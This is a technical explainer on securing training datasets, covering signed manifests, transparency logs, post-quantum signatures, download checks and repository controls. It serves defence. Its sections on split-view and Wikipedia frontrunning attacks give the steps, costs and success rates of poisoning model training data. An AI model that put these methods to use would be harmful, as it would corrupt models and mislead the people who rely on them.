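A signature is also poor evidence of when somebody signed. Stokes and colleagues point out that the date comes from a local clock, which an attacker may have set. To get a trusted timestamp without revealing the data, the agency sends the hash of its signed record to a timestamping authority. This outside service adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result.

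The timestamp proves that the record existed by that time, but not that anyone measured the river then, because a fabricated record can also get an accurate timestamp.

### Transparency logs

The agency, or a thief with its key, could prepare two versions of release 600, have both timestamped, and send one to the university and the other to a newspaper. Both versions would pass every check described so far. A transparency log makes this much harder to hide because everyone can consult the same list of releases.

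The log is itself a Merkle tree whose leaves are release records from many publishers, in order of arrival. Its operator regularly signs the latest root. A publisher who submits a record gets back a proof that it is in the tree. Anyone who saved yesterday's root can ask for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. An operator who had removed or altered one of those entries could not produce this proof.

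Stokes and colleagues included a log of this kind, called a provenance ledger, in their 2021 system. The ledger returned a receipt that consumers could check without contacting it, and it established the order in which publishers had released their data. They adapted the system from one for authenticating news photographs and video, and built it as a web service. They presented the system as a way to prevent data poisoning, but it only prevents poisoning that happens after the publisher has signed the data.

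Dahme suggests publishing the root in a Git repository, a blockchain or the Certificate Transparency logs. Git is the weakest of these, because an administrator can rewrite a repository's history, and only people with earlier copies would know. Certificate Transparency logs accept only website certificates, so a dataset publisher needs a general-purpose log instead.

A dishonest log operator could show different logs to different people. Some logs therefore have witnesses, independent organisations that check each new root against the last and countersign it. A log will also accept a forged release signed with the agency's stolen key. The forgery is then publicly visible, but the agency still has to notice it. The simplest way is to set up an automatic alert for every new entry in the agency's name.

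### Getting the public key to consumers

Consumers need to get the agency's public key through a channel that a forger does not control, so the agency should publish the key, or its hash, in at least two places away from the data server before the first release. For example, it could print the hash in an official gazette and hand the key to the university in person.

Stokes and colleagues rely on the certificate authorities that already vouch for secure websites. They expected signers of datasets to be easier to identify than publishers of photographs and video, because there are far fewer datasets. Hugging Face alone now hosts more than a million public datasets, so that argument is weaker than it was in 2021. A certificate for "National Rivers Agency" also won't alert a consumer who doesn't know that the real body is the National Water Agency.

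### BagIt, Sigstore, The Update Framework and timestamps

Publishers can use an existing format called BagIt, a folder layout that libraries use to transfer collections. The data goes in one folder, with a manifest of file hashes beside it and usually a second manifest for the descriptive files. The standard does not include signatures, so publishers would have to add their own.

Sigstore is a free signing service that software developers use. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and their software creates a new key. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the key to the account. The software signs the file, records the signature in Sigstore's public log, Rekor, and discards the key.

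The Update Framework (TUF) came out of research on how attackers abuse software updates. It divides authority among several sets of keys. Staff keep the root keys offline and use them to authorize the others. A second set signs the list of files and their hashes, a third signs the list of current version numbers, and a fourth signs a short notice that points to the latest list of version numbers and soon expires. TUF calls this notice a timestamp, although no outside authority is involved. A consumer's software rejects an expired notice and any version older than one it has already seen.

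| Tool | Key management | When a server offers an old version | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagIt | No keys | Accepts it | Free software and little staff time |
| Sigstore | No lasting key, but the publisher must protect a login account | Accepts it, though the log may show a newer release | Free, but the account name becomes public |
| The Update Framework | Several keys, with the root keys offline | Rejects it if the consumer has seen a newer one or the notice has expired | Free software, but staff must run it and consumers need compatible software |
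| Trusted timestamps | The timestamping authority holds the key | Accepts it, but shows its age | Free or a small fee |

TUF is worth the effort for the river archive because the forecasting team downloads new files automatically every day, and an old version could lack the readings that show a flood. The agency can list only the release record in TUF and use the Merkle tree to verify the million files. A consumer who connects for the first time has no earlier version to compare with, so the agency should keep the expiry period short, perhaps two days.

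A laboratory that releases one dataset a year would find TUF a burden and should use BagIt with Sigstore. Timestamps take so little effort that publishers should get them whether or not they use TUF.

### Stolen and lost keys

The private key that signs each night's release has to be on a computer in regular use, which makes it the key most likely to leak. The root keys can stay in hardware security modules, devices that sign without releasing the key. The agency might hold three root keys and require signatures from any two. A thief would then have to steal two keys, and if an officer lost one, the agency could still sign with the remaining two.

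After a theft, the agency revokes the key by announcing that nobody should trust it any longer, and designates a new one. It then has to decide what to do about earlier signatures. Suppose a thief copies the nightly key on day 900 and the agency finds out on day 950. Releases with a timestamp from before day 900 are still good. For releases from the next 50 days, the agency can compare the log with its own records and disown any it does not recognise.

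Without timestamps, the thief could backdate a forgery to day 600, so the agency would have to withdraw everything the key had signed. If the agency cannot establish when the theft happened, the safe cut-off is the last day it knows the key was secure.

Consumers also have to learn of the revocation, and an attacker who controls their connection may block the announcement. Expiry dates limit the damage because the consumer's software rejects expired information even if no warning arrives. TUF also supports replacing root keys, but the consumer's software accepts the new set only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones have signed the change.

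With Sigstore, a publisher has no long-lived signing key that a thief could steal, but a thief who gets into the publisher's account can sign until the owner recovers the account. The log records each of those signatures, so the owner can find them all afterwards.

### Why official guidance asks for quantum-resistant signatures

SHA-256 is a safe choice of hash. A quantum computer would speed up the search for an input that matches a given hash, but Dahme notes that SHA-256 would still have 128-bit security, so an attacker would need about 2^128 steps. The Merkle tree therefore needs no change.

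The signature is the weak part because a large quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one, using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. The method applies to RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, which have made up most of the signatures in use.

The danger for a public archive is forgery. Dahme describes a "harvest-now, forge-later" threat, in which an attacker saves signed manifests today and forges provenance records once the technology allows. The attacker would not need the saved manifests, except as models to imitate, because the attack starts from the public key.

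Replacing a signature method takes years because every consumer's software has to accept the new one, so governments started before any quantum computer could break the current methods. The 2025 guidance on AI data security from the NSA and its partners recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the US government's transition.

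The main replacement is ML-DSA, a signature standard that NIST published in 2024. It comes in three strengths, and Dahme used the middle one, ML-DSA-65. Valsorda (2026) explains in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the NSA's rules for national security systems require the strongest, ML-DSA-87.

ML-DSA signatures are large. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, a popular older method. If the agency signed each of its million files separately, the signatures would take up 4.6 gigabytes, more than the water-level data. A single signature on the release record avoids this. To check one file, a consumer needs only that signature, the record and the 640-byte proof.

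### The December 2026 announcements

The matter became more urgent on 2 December 2026, when ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the US government's main cybersecurity offices, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA issued technical guidance the same day, mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors. A water agency probably doesn't have to follow it, but has good reason to.

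Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their joint statement that the government had been referring to their findings. They describe the weaknesses as flaws in the mathematics that have always existed. A publisher therefore has to replace an affected method, since patching the software that runs it cannot fix it. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner.

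The companies do not name the affected algorithms or the models that found the weaknesses. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. They also do not disclose how much computing power an attack would take, or whether an attacker could forge signatures, read encrypted messages or both.

The NSA's guidance does not fill these gaps. In it, the agency tells operators to record which algorithms their systems use for signatures and certificates, and to look in particular for any missing from its approved lists. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that a missing algorithm is not necessarily insecure, because the NSA typically approves only one from each broad family. Valsorda tries to infer the affected algorithms from the guidance. Hurst (2026) is less confident of that reading and argues in *Why the NSA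 wants you to hurry* that the public wording is not enough to determine which algorithms are affected. Hurst adds that people can know what to do without determining this, which seems right for a dataset publisher.

Some publishers may hesitate to use ML-DSA because its security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against ML-DSA, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far from feasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

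Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they announced in December are unrelated to the lattice work. NIST (2026) assessed the results Anthropic reported and remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the lattice attack soon, though it is unclear whether this will make the standards easier to break. The panel recommends the highest security level that an application can support, combinations of methods that use different mathematics, and systems whose methods are easy to replace. The river agency could follow this advice by signing each release record twice, once with ML-DSA-87 and once with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hashes. Consumers' software must require both signatures, because if it accepted either one alone, a forger would have to break only the weaker method.

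Some of the agency's partners may not be able to check ML-DSA signatures yet. The NSA's guidance gives RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the P-384 elliptic curve as the minimum for root keys when operators update their systems. Valsorda treats these as a stopgap, because a quantum computer would break both.

Adding a new signature does not help while consumers still accept the old key's signature alone, so the agency has to set a date after which consumers' software will refuse data signed only with the old key. The timestamping authority, the log operator and any certificate authority must also change their signing methods, or a forger could attack their signatures instead.

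The agency needs to protect old releases before anyone can forge their signatures. Each release record contains the hash of the previous one, so a new signature and timestamp on the latest record cover the whole series back to day 1, and the agency does not have to re-sign all thousand releases. It should first compare the old records with the log and the university's copy, because the new signature will also cover any forged record already in the series.

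## Checking a dataset at download

The agency's hashes and signatures protect only the consumers who check them. Checking is easy for the university, because one publisher issues the whole river archive and signs a list of its files. It is harder for a developer who downloads images from the addresses in an index, because millions of websites may host those images and their owners never promised to leave them unchanged.

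### Accepting a download

The university should get the agency's public key before it downloads any data, and not from the data server. It can then proceed as follows:

1. Download the release record and the manifest. Verify the signature on the record, check that the release is no older than the last one accepted, and check that the manifest produces the Merkle root in the record.
2. Stop if any of these checks fails.
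3. Download the data to a temporary folder and hash every file.
4. Compare the folder with the manifest, noting missing and extra files as well as files that differ.
5. Put every file that fails into quarantine, a folder that no training program can read.
6. Move the matching files to permanent storage and record the result.

The university has to stop when the manifest fails because a forger's files will match a forger's manifest perfectly.

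The temporary folder keeps other programs from using a file before it has been checked. The script in *Verify downloads with cURL and b2sum*, a guide from the file-processing company Transloadit, creates the final file only after the hash matches. The guide notes that even an empty file passes if its hash is the expected one. Nothing else should write to the folder during the check, a precaution also given in Transloadit's *Verify artifact manifests with b2sum and GNU Parallel*.

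When a file fails, the university should download it again, preferably over a different network. If the second copy passes, the first was probably damaged on the way. If it fails too, the file on the server probably differs from the one the agency signed, and somebody should phone the agency. The university should not paste the new hash into the manifest just to make the error go away. The developers of jup, a tool for installing software packages, tell users not to replace a hash or switch off checking until they have found out independently why the bytes changed.

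The record should include the date, the release number, the hash of the public key, the software version and the outcome for every file that failed. For example, it might show that release 1,000 listed 1,000,000 files, of which the university accepted 999,996, quarantined three and never received one. The accepted files are usable because each matched its hash. But the university should check which four files were left out, because a flood model could perform worse if they all come from the day of a flood.

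Many publishers provide hashes but no signature. NIST's *SHA-256 hash file for nominal 3.5 mL injection scan 2*, for example, is a Data.gov entry for the hash of a set of CT scans. Digital Corpora's *SHA2-256 and SHA3-256* describes an archive that publishes two kinds of hash for its files. It also warns against treating the ETag, a label that Amazon's storage service attaches to each file, as an MD5 hash.

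In *File checksums* on Hugging Face, jwkirchenbauer asked for hashes to verify a large download, and a staff member replied that each large file's storage name is its SHA-256 hash. Checking a file against that name will reveal a broken download, but not a file replaced by an intruder at the host, who could rename the replacement to match its hash. In *Checksums*, andrewghazi made a similar request about a pathology dataset, and its maintainers suggested loading every sample to see whether the program ran without errors. That would expose a truncated file, but not an image with altered contents, which would still load normally.

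### Why spot checks are weak

The university might hope to save time by hashing a random sample. Suppose an intruder has altered 100 of the million files and the university checks 10,000. Each altered file has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all 100 escape is about 0.99^100, or 37%. The university therefore finds at least one altered file only 63% of the time. In general, for N files of which K are altered, a sample of n finds at least one with probability:

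```
P = 1 - C(N-K, n) / C(N, n)  ≈  1 - (1 - n/N)^K
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b files from a. The approximation is very close at these sizes.

| Altered files in 1,000,000 | Chance that 10,000 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 10 | 10% | About 259,000 |
| 1 | 1% | 950,000 |

Sampling is good at detecting widespread damage, such as a faulty disk that scrambles one file in a hundred, but if an intruder changes a single file, such as the one for gauge 417 on day 600, the university would have to check almost every file to be reasonably sure of finding it. Even a successful sample usually finds only one or two of the altered files, so the university would still have to hash the rest.

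A laptop can hash the whole archive in minutes, so there is little reason to hash only a sample of the files. Sampling makes more sense for checks that need a person, such as comparing a recorded peak with a photograph of the river.

### Split-view poisoning

An index dataset lists the addresses of images stored elsewhere. Its publisher can sign the list, but the signature will remain valid even if every image changes. In split-view poisoning, an attacker replaces the content at a listed address after the curator has seen it.

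For example, an index might list a photograph on a local history website with the caption "River in flood at gauge 417". If the owner stops paying for the site's domain name, a stranger can buy it and put a picture of a dry riverbed at the same address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets a dry riverbed labelled as a flood. The stranger cannot change the caption, because it is stored in the index, but does not need to know when anyone will download the image.

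Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how easy this was for ten datasets, three of face pictures and seven of images with captions. From two data centres, they looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups showed that the name did not exist. They then checked whether a registrar was selling each expired domain. The results for six of the datasets are below.

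| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 | Cryptographic hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | Before the study |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | Before the study |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | Added afterwards |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | Added afterwards |
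| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | None |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | Added afterwards |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M by buying expired domains for $60 a year. In LAION-400M that is about 41,000 images, and earlier experiments had poisoned models with a similar or smaller share. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but when Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release, $1,000 would already buy control of 0.1% of it. Its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, and some domains had expired in the meantime.

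The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands, so the team also measured how many people were still downloading them. They bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged requests starting in August 2022. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other crawlers. To exclude these, the team counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the six domains, including some from each. At least half of that address's requests to the domains also had to be for the dataset.

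Even under these strict rules, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They answered every request with a "not found" message instead.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They looked for domains that had changed owner and were serving changed images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 175 million images had changed in some way, but the team examined only a few thousand of the 4 million domains involved and found none that were malicious. The search does not cover the years since.

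The measurements of expired domains are about four years old. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports more recent figures for DataComp, another large image index. By 3 April 2026, its download program had tried 371.8 million addresses and retrieved 76.1% of them. Another 2.9%, or 10.9 million, failed because the program could not find the domain name. This is higher than the 2022 figure for any of the seven captioned datasets, but the figures are not directly comparable, because a single failed lookup can be a temporary fault and does not necessarily mean that an attacker can buy the domain.

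Links were already disappearing before that. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports a download success rate below 90% for DataComp. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that more than 21% of the addresses sampled from CommonPool, the collection behind DataComp, no longer worked.

### What strict checking costs

The defence against split-view poisoning is to put a hash of each image in the index. The consumer's software then hashes each download and discards any that does not match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Three web datasets released after the team's paper first appeared still had no hashes. *DataComp* (2023) does include a SHA-256 hash for every image and describes it as a safeguard against poisoning.

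A hash can only show whether an image has changed since the hash was computed. If a publisher adds hashes several years late by downloading the images again, any image that an attacker has already substituted will match its new hash. Publishers should therefore compute the hashes from the original download, if anyone still has it.

Strict checking also discards many harmless images. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again from the same addresses and compared the images with the original files from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a developer who required exact matches would have kept a third of the dataset. The other 1.8 million images still online had changed, often for ordinary reasons such as a website resizing or recompressing its pictures.

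By comparison, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.08% of this dataset, or about 2,600 images. To keep those out, the developer would have had to discard nearly 700 images for each one the attacker might have controlled. The discarded images would include every image from websites that recompress all their pictures, which could remove whole subjects from the dataset.

### Perceptual hashes

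A perceptual hash stays the same, or nearly the same, when an image changes only slightly. *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018) explains a simple version. The software shrinks the image to 8 by 8 pixels, converts it to shades of grey and works out the average brightness. It writes a 1 for each pixel brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one, which gives 64 bits. Resizing or recompressing a photograph rarely changes more than a few of these bits, but either would completely change its SHA-256 hash. A developer who used perceptual hashes could therefore keep many of the 1.8 million changed images.

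Different pictures can have the same perceptual hash. If a photograph of a flood has bright sky in its top half and dark water in its bottom half, the hash is 32 ones followed by 32 zeros. A dry road under the same sky could produce the same bits. More sophisticated methods avoid such obvious coincidences, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could adjust a poisoned image until its hash matched the original's. The perceptual hashes that came with COYO-700M help find harmless changes but do not stop this attack.

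A developer who cannot accept losing most of a dataset could combine perceptual hashes with the ownership records that Carlini and colleagues used in their search. The software would accept an image if it matches exactly, or if it still looks similar and the domain has not changed owners since the publisher compiled the index. This would stop someone who buys an expired domain, but not someone who breaks into a website or already owns one. It is a reasonable compromise for an experiment, but accepting only exact matches is safer for a model that will make decisions about people.

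### Storing a copy

Developers don't have to choose between strict and lenient checks if the publisher stores the images. Everyone then downloads the same bytes, so a hash mismatch again indicates a problem. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose publishers archive the images because links on the open web change, and to spare the original hosts, often public institutions, the cost of serving every download.

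*Public Domain 12M* can distribute the images themselves because they are free of copyright. Publishers of other datasets often distribute only the images' web addresses because they have no right to share the files. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) therefore recommends openly licensed images as an alternative to LAION's. Storage is another obstacle, since a full download of LAION-5B took 240 terabytes even after the software had shrunk the images.

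Stored copies also raise a privacy problem. If a woman deletes a photograph of herself from her website, people who later download an index dataset will not get it from that address, but a stored copy of the dataset would still include it. The publisher of a stored dataset therefore needs a way to remove images on request and must then issue a new manifest and version number. When an image has to be replaced, *Public Domain 12M*'s publishers choose a similar one from about 25 million other public-domain images.

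A developer who has to use an index can download its contents once, check them and keep that copy for later projects. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on sabotaging image classifiers, similarly recommends keeping a clean master copy and comparing training data with that copy's hashes. The developer's copy will contain any image that was poisoned before the download, but later changes to the websites cannot affect it.

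### Download tools that ignore hashes

Hashes in an index have no effect unless the download software compares them with the images. PubFig and FaceScrub both included hashes before 2023, but neither came with an official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes, and the PubFig script did so only if the user ran a second program. One version of LAION-5B also came with hashes, but they were computed from the text of each address and caption, so no program could have used them to check an image.

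Most people download large image datasets with a free program called img2dataset, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Carlini and colleagues added an option that checks each image against a published SHA-256 hash. According to a 2024 copy of the program's instructions, this option is off by default, and the user has to name the index column that contains the hashes. The instructions suggest it for people who want to be "extra safe", and warn that some of the rejected images are still good.

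The example in those instructions uses MD5, which is a poor choice. An attacker can prepare a harmless image and a poisoned one with the same MD5 hash, wait for a curator to index the harmless one, and then replace it with the poisoned one. *Trainwreck* recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 instead.

By default, img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of each image as it arrives and saves the hash with the caption. A team that forgot to turn on checking can therefore compare the saved hashes with the index afterwards, without downloading anything again. The program also resizes images before storing them, so the stored files will not match the published hashes. The team should make its own manifest of the stored files to detect later changes.

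Software libraries can also drop support for integrity checks. *HashChecker*, part of a companion library to the widely used AI framework PyTorch, compared each file's hash with a supplied one before passing the file on. Its developers planned to delete it in October 2024, along with the rest of its data-loading toolkit. After upgrading such software, users should confirm that their program still rejects a deliberately altered test file.

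### Checking data as it is loaded

Months can pass between a download and the training run, and someone inside the organisation could alter the stored files in that time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) cite the case of an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. They argue that developers should ideally verify data every time they use it, and built a system called Sentry to make this fast enough.

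Sentry does the hashing on the graphics processor (GPU) that trains the model. Training programs shuffle their data, which makes an ordinary hash of the whole dataset awkward because it depends on the order of the files. Sentry instead hashes each item separately and adds up the results:

```
T = h(x_1) + h(x_2) + ... + h(x_n)
```

Sentry treats each 64-byte hash as 32 numbers and discards any overflow when it adds them. The total is the same in any order, so Sentry can keep a running sum as shuffled batches arrive. If the dataset combines files from several publishers, it keeps a separate sum for each. At the end, it checks each total against that publisher's signature.

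Gan and Ghodsi tested this on 50,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and 40,000 short texts from HellaSwag. With 32 items in a batch, checking took 13% of the loading and preparation time for the images and 5% for the texts. On an ordinary processor, it took 41% and 76%. The stored hashes and source labels took up 6.5% and 5% extra space. These datasets are small, and the results may not hold for large photographs or long documents. However, a CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 bytes, about the size of one river file.

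Sentry can check the signature only after the last batch, when the model has already trained on all the data once. If the check fails, the team has to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. The sum is also easier to forge than an ordinary hash of the same length, because an attacker who controls many files can look for a combination of changes that leaves the sum the same. A team that adopts this design should ask a cryptographer whether 64 bytes is long enough.

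As Gan and Ghodsi describe it, Sentry hashes only the pixels of each image, so it would miss a label attack like Dahme's unless it also hashed each label with its image.

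## Controlling and recording changes inside a repository

Consumers who check their downloads find out about a bad change only after it happens. The host can often prevent the change, and can also keep the earlier version and record who made the change. The water agency hosts its own archive, so its staff are responsible for this work.

### Who may write

Most people only need to read a repository. The agency should give everyone else the narrowest permission that lets them do their work. For example, the program that uploads 1,000 new files each day needs permission to create files but not to replace them. If someone steals that program's password or access token on day 1,000, they can add false files for that day but cannot change the 999,000 files from earlier days.

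Corrections replace existing files, so the agency should require two people to make them. One employee uploads the corrected file to a holding area, and another compares it with the raw file and publishes it. The software has to enforce this by rejecting an approval from the account that uploaded the file. It should also attach the approval to the file's hash, or somebody could swap the file between approval and publication. Two people can still make the same mistake or conspire, but a thief with one stolen account can no longer alter files already in the archive.

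Administrators are harder to restrict because anyone who can change permissions can give themselves both roles. The agency can require a second administrator to confirm every permission change and can alert someone outside the team to each one.

### Leaked credentials

Permissions do not stop someone who logs in with another person's credentials. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) reported that Truffle Security had scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The company was reporting its own scan, and it sells software for finding exposed passwords and tokens, so it benefits if the results worry people. However, it counted only credentials that it had confirmed were live. The post is dated 1 June 2026 but mentions the Hugging Face intrusion that became public in July, so Truffle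 Security must have published or revised it later.

The affected datasets are under 1% of those on the platform. The credentials in them include 8,594 working database logins and 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects. Others would let a thief alter data or code that the public downloads. These include 237 Hugging Face tokens with write permission and 223 GitHub tokens with full write access to code.

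If a hydrologist publishes a dataset with analysis code that accidentally includes her access token, anyone who downloads it can log in as her and replace files in any other dataset the token covers. The changes will appear under her name in the host's log, and intrusion detection may miss them.

The owner of a leaked credential has to cancel it, because other people may have copied the file before it was deleted. Ayrey describes a lending company's Amazon key that somebody pasted into a chatbot. The key ended up in a public collection of chatbot conversations and then appeared in about 18 copies. Many owners don't cancel their leaked credentials. When Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) rechecked 10,616 leaked Amazon keys in August, 88% still worked, and the median working key was five years old.

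Hosts can scan every upload for access tokens they have issued and revoke any they find without waiting for the owner. They can also issue tokens that expire within hours. Publishers should keep their signing keys off the host, so that someone who steals a write token cannot sign a manifest for the files they replace.

### Versions and corrections

When the agency corrects gauge 417's peak from 2.40 to 4.20, it should publish the corrected file as a new version and keep the old one available, because a team that trained a model on the old file may need it to explain the model's behaviour. Each version needs a permanent identifier. Many repositories use a DOI, a registered name that leads to the dataset even if its web address changes.

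Three well-known systems handle changes differently. Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN, accepts research files of any kind. Dataverse is software from Harvard that universities and other institutions use to run their own repositories. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) holds the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules.

| System | What the identifier covers | How corrections appear | Review before publication |
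|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo | One DOI for each version, and another that leads to the latest | Changed files normally need a new version, but owners can edit the description without one | Only if the depositor submits to a community that reviews |
| Dataverse | One DOI for all versions, which have numbers such as 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 | Changed files need a new whole number, while a changed description may need only a new decimal | A curator, if the institution chooses |
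| PDB | One code for all versions of an entry | New atomic coordinates make a major version, and smaller changes a minor one | Expert staff, for every entry |

Zenodo's system is the best of the three for recording what a model trained on, because each DOI identifies one set of files. A developer who cites only a Dataverse DOI or a PDB code leaves out the version. The PDB also offers only the latest minor version of each major version for download, so a small correction can replace the exact file that somebody used. However, the PDB's review is by far the strongest of the three, though it is hard to copy without specialist staff.

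Anyone using a DOI relies on the host to supply the right files, because the DOI is not computed from the data. Developers should therefore also record the dataset's hash or Merkle root.

When a publisher has to withdraw data, for instance because a file reveals a landowner's address, the host should leave a page at the same identifier to explain what was there, when it was removed and why. All three systems do something like this.

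Hosts also delete old versions to save space. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017* survives because someone deposited it in Dryad, a research repository. The depositor explained that Wikimedia deleted its dumps after about six months and that other researchers would need these files to reproduce published work.

### A change log that nobody can skip

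If staff have to fill in a change log by hand, they will sometimes forget. The agency's storage software should instead write the log entry itself before it makes a change, and refuse the change if it cannot write the entry. The entry for the correction to gauge 417 might look like this:

```
entry:        88214
time:         2027-02-27T09:41:07Z
file:         level-417-600
old hash:     9c1e04...
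new hash:     41b7d2...
uploaded by:  r-moss
approved by:  j-berg
reason:       digits swapped; raw file has 13.78 ft
previous:     e07a5f...
```

The last line of each log entry is the hash of the previous entry, so anyone who deletes or edits an old entry breaks the chain unless they also recompute every later entry. To guard against such recomputation, the agency can keep the log on a separate machine with different administrators and send its newest hash to an outside transparency log each night.

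Somebody with direct access to the disk could still change a file without using the storage software. To detect this, the agency runs a program every night that starts from the last verified manifest and applies the logged changes to work out which hash each file should have. The program then hashes the actual files. If a file differs and the log has no entry for it, either the disk is faulty or somebody bypassed the storage software. The comparison takes minutes for a 3-gigabyte archive.

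A public edit history can change over time, so consumers shouldn't assume it is a fixed record. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Document edit history shift*, an entry in the task tracker that Wikimedia's engineers use, the edit history in Wikimedia's databases is "not entirely immutable", and nobody had documented how it shifts. A researcher who counts the edits made in 2015 may get a different total when repeating the count next year.

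### What CoreTrustSeal certification covers

Outsiders usually cannot inspect a host's permissions or logs, so they may look for a certificate. CoreTrustSeal, which certifies research repositories, assesses them against 16 requirements. The current set (CoreTrustSeal, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. The previous set's headings include provenance and authenticity, storage and integrity, and security.

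A repository applying for CoreTrustSeal certification responds to each requirement, supplies evidence and rates its own compliance. Reviewers then examine the application, and CoreTrustSeal's *Best Practice for Reviewers* (2026) tells them to explain any disagreement with the repository's rating. A certificate lasts three years. CoreTrustSeal describes a European scheme in which its certification is the lowest of three levels, below an extended assessment under a German standard and a formal one under ISO 16363.

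Certification reviewers check whether a repository has suitable procedures and can document them. They do not recompute its file hashes, try to break into its servers or judge whether its data is correct. A certified repository could hold the false peak for gauge 417, and it could stop following a procedure the month after approval.

A repository's CoreTrustSeal application is more informative to a data consumer than its certificate. CoreTrustSeal publishes every approved application, so a developer can read how a repository says it handles corrections and then check this against a dataset that has been corrected. CoreTrustSeal's requirements are on Zenodo as "Version v1" with an MD5 hash beside the file. The hash is enough to detect a corrupted download, but not a substitute file that an attacker prepared in advance.

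### Edits made just before a snapshot

Vandalism captured in a snapshot stays there after volunteers remove it from the live page, and it passes into every dataset made from that snapshot. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker exploits this by making a malicious edit shortly before a scheduled snapshot. The edit has to last only a few minutes, whereas split-view poisoning requires the attacker to control a web address until the victim downloads from it.

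In their 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues estimated how well frontrunning would work on Wikipedia. At the time, Wikimedia copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs went through the articles in a fixed order, which took nearly a day. From the timing of earlier snapshots, the team could usually predict to within about half an hour when the programs would reach a given article.

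The researchers considered it unethical to test the attack with real edits, so they used 18 months of past edits, up to June 2022, to estimate how long a bad edit lasts. They identified reversions by their comments and measured the time since the preceding edit. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after that edit.

They estimated from these two measurements that an attacker could get bad edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into the snapshot, assuming that Wikipedia neither blocks the attacker nor limits the number of edits. In practice Wikipedia would do both long before anyone had vandalised several million articles, so the figure is better understood as the chance that a single edit succeeds.

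In other ways the estimate is low. The team knew only a range of times when each article could have been copied, so it counted an edit as successful only if the attacker made it before the earliest possible time and it survived until the latest. It also allowed only one attempt per article, whereas an attacker interested in a single article could restore the edit each time somebody removed it.

Many smaller Wikipedia editions were more exposed. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher rate than English, and the median was 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Developers also rely more on Wikipedia for languages with little other text online.

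One defence is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker then has to keep a bad edit in place for much of the snapshot to be sure that it is copied. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to remove and the snapshot is spread evenly over 24 hours, this defence protects 1 − 2.5/24, or about 89.5%, of articles. The calculation assumes that the attacker does not use extra accounts to restore the edit.

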